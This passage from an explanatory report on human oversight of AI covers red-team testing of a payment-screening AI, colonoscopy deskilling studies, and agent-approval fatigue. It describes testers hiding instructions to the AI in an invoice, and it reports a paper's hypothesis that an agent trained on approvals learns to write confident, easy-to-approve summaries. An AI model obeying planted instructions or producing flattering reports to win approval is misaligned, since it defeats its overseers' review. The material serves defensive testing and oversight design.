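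An impostor can also keep trying. If the officer and the AI together have a 95% chance of stopping each forged request, independent of the others, an impostor who sends 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one payment. His chances improve if he learns from each refusal. The company should therefore report how often a persistent attacker succeeds within a set number of attempts, as well as the share of forged requests it stops.

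To test this, the company's auditors could hire outside security specialists to play the impostor. In the first stage, the specialists would know only what an outsider could find, such as staff names and the chief executive's published statements. In the second, they would also get a copy of the AI, so they could try hundreds of messages privately and send only the best. After each attempt, they would learn whether the office had paid, held or refused the request, and could revise their plan. They would earn a bonus for each payment released to an account the company secretly controls.

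The testers should be free to attack any part of the process. They might hide instructions to the AI in an invoice, ask a supplier's clerk to change the phone number in the directory, or pose as the manager who can lift a hold. They might also send dozens of odd but harmless requests first, so that the officers tire of the warnings before the real attempt. The rules would forbid making threats or contacting staff at home, and the officers would know that tests take place but not when.

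The auditors would randomly assign attacks to officers who have the AI and officers who don't. They would also mix in awkward but genuine requests, such as an urgent payment for a real acquisition or a warning from a whistleblower, and count how many the office wrongly delays or ignores.

After the company fixes the weaknesses, the specialists try again, along with a new team that has no habits from the first round. If nobody gets through, the company has learned how much effort its defences withstood, but a criminal gang may have more time and fewer rules, and could still get through.

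### Whether people lose their skill

Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills they stopped using. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of this from medical AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how often doctors found adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer.

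Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the introduction than before.

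The study had no group of doctors who worked without the AI throughout, so another change that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

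The procedures with AI add to the doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors who had already lost skill. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both have fallen anyway. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per procedure did not change.

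A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
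|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, however, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last period, and ordinary learning in the months in between could have hidden a loss of skill.

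The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using the AI. A third study fits that explanation less well. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In the unaided procedures, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving and the others showed no significant change. However, three years is long enough for other kinds of learning to have offset a loss.

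People who learn with an AI from the beginning have less skill to lose, but they may never acquire the skill in the first place. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore plausible but not clearly established, and its size in other work is unknown. A company can check for deskilling by introducing the AI to its offices in random order and testing every officer without the AI each quarter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 80% to 70%, the company needs about 290 test decisions in each period. One officer is unlikely to supply that many, so the company would have to pool results across officers.

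### Unaided practice

One remedy is to have people regularly work without the AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, as Bainbridge did for plant operators. The Polish figures give some reason for caution. After the AI was introduced, doctors did 648 of 1,382 procedures (47%) without it. If they did lose skill, this much unaided practice did not prevent it.

That doesn't show practice is useless. The doctors' skills might have declined further without it, and doctors don't find out what they missed in an unaided colonoscopy. Practice probably works better when people learn the right answer soon afterwards. The finance officer could spend one morning a month judging old and seeded requests without the AI's verdicts, then go through her mistakes with an auditor.

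She could also handle some live requests unaided, with the AI checking them after she has decided and before the money leaves. Her decisions would still measure how well she works unaided, and the company wouldn't have to accept extra fraud so that she can practice. These sessions will show whether she is losing her skill, even if they do little to preserve it.

### When an AI agent asks for approval

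In the August 2026 position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. They argue that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities needed to oversee it.

They describe several ways this could happen. An agent produces plans, reasoning and records faster than a person can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. The person gets tired and approves without looking closely, and she loses practice and awareness, as Bainbridge's operators did. If the developer then treats her approvals as signs of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, which makes careful review even less likely.

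The argument about attention is the most convincing, since it agrees with decades of research on monitoring. The evidence for a lasting loss of ability is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' own accounts of losing concentration, and on a study that found less brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. We would expect people to show less mental activity while handing over part of a task, and the study's finding doesn't show how well they would write later without the model. The training loop is plausible, given what experiments have found about flattery, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and do not measure it.

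Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to overseeing agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine judges a page, whereas someone overseeing an agent has to follow a plan while it is running, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference between the tasks is real, but the speed of change is only a reason to keep testing and doesn't show that adaptation will fail. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but think that tired people will not read the explanations and records, and that companies also need to provide breaks, rotation and rewards for careful review.

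Their paper reports no experiment on whether the proposed remedies work with agents. For instance, they state that having people commit to a view first prevents anchoring, but the results described earlier are too mixed to support that claim. Their case does show that a company should not count an approval button as a safeguard until it has tested the people who press it. It does not show that effective oversight is impossible, and the remedies they recommend assume that it is possible.

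The finance officer would become the overseer of an agent if the company let the AI match invoices, update supplier records and prepare batches of payments for her to approve. The company should then test the new arrangement from the beginning.

### Signs of failure and grounds for withdrawal

Several warning signs appear in ordinary records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest the first four in this table. Each can have an innocent explanation, so a company should investigate before acting on it.

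| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | Practice has made officers faster | Compare how many seeded errors they catch in short and long reviews |
| Complex requests take no longer than simple ones | The screen makes the important facts easy to see | Seed errors into complex requests |
| Officers overrule the AI less often | The AI has improved | Test the AI alone on newly verified requests |
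| Officers open fewer records for large payments | The first screen already shows enough | Find out whether the errors they missed were in unopened records |
| Officers give the same reason and confidence every time | The requests were alike | Have an auditor review a sample without seeing their answers |
| Unaided accuracy falls | The test requests were harder | Compare officers who don't yet use the AI |

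The company should decide before launch what would make it withdraw the AI, because managers who have paid for a system can usually find a reason to keep it running for another month. Someone outside the payment office, such as the head of audit, should have the authority to switch it off.

Some events justify suspending the AI's advice the same day. These include an unauthorised change to its instructions, an attack that the hired specialists can repeat at will, and the discovery that the AI had stopped checking payments and no alarm had gone off.

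Other problems show up only when the company counts errors. Suppose officers normally miss 10% of seeded errors, and the company plants 40 each quarter. It could stop showing the AI's verdicts if officers miss eight or more in a quarter. Chance alone would trigger this rule in about 4% of quarters, but if the miss rate rose to 30%, the rule would trigger in about 94%. The company should also withdraw the advice if officers' mistakes do more harm overall with it than in the original unaided test, after adjusting for any change in the requests. If officers with the advice do better than they did unaided but worse than the AI alone, changing who decides which requests may help.

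Withdrawing an AI that people have relied on for years is also risky, because they may now be worse at the job than they were before they had it. The company can hide the AI's verdicts but keep the account comparisons, the supplier directory and the rule about telephone calls, none of which needs the AI. A second person can check large payments until the officers' unaided scores recover. Switching the AI off for one announced day each quarter would show whether the office can still manage without it.
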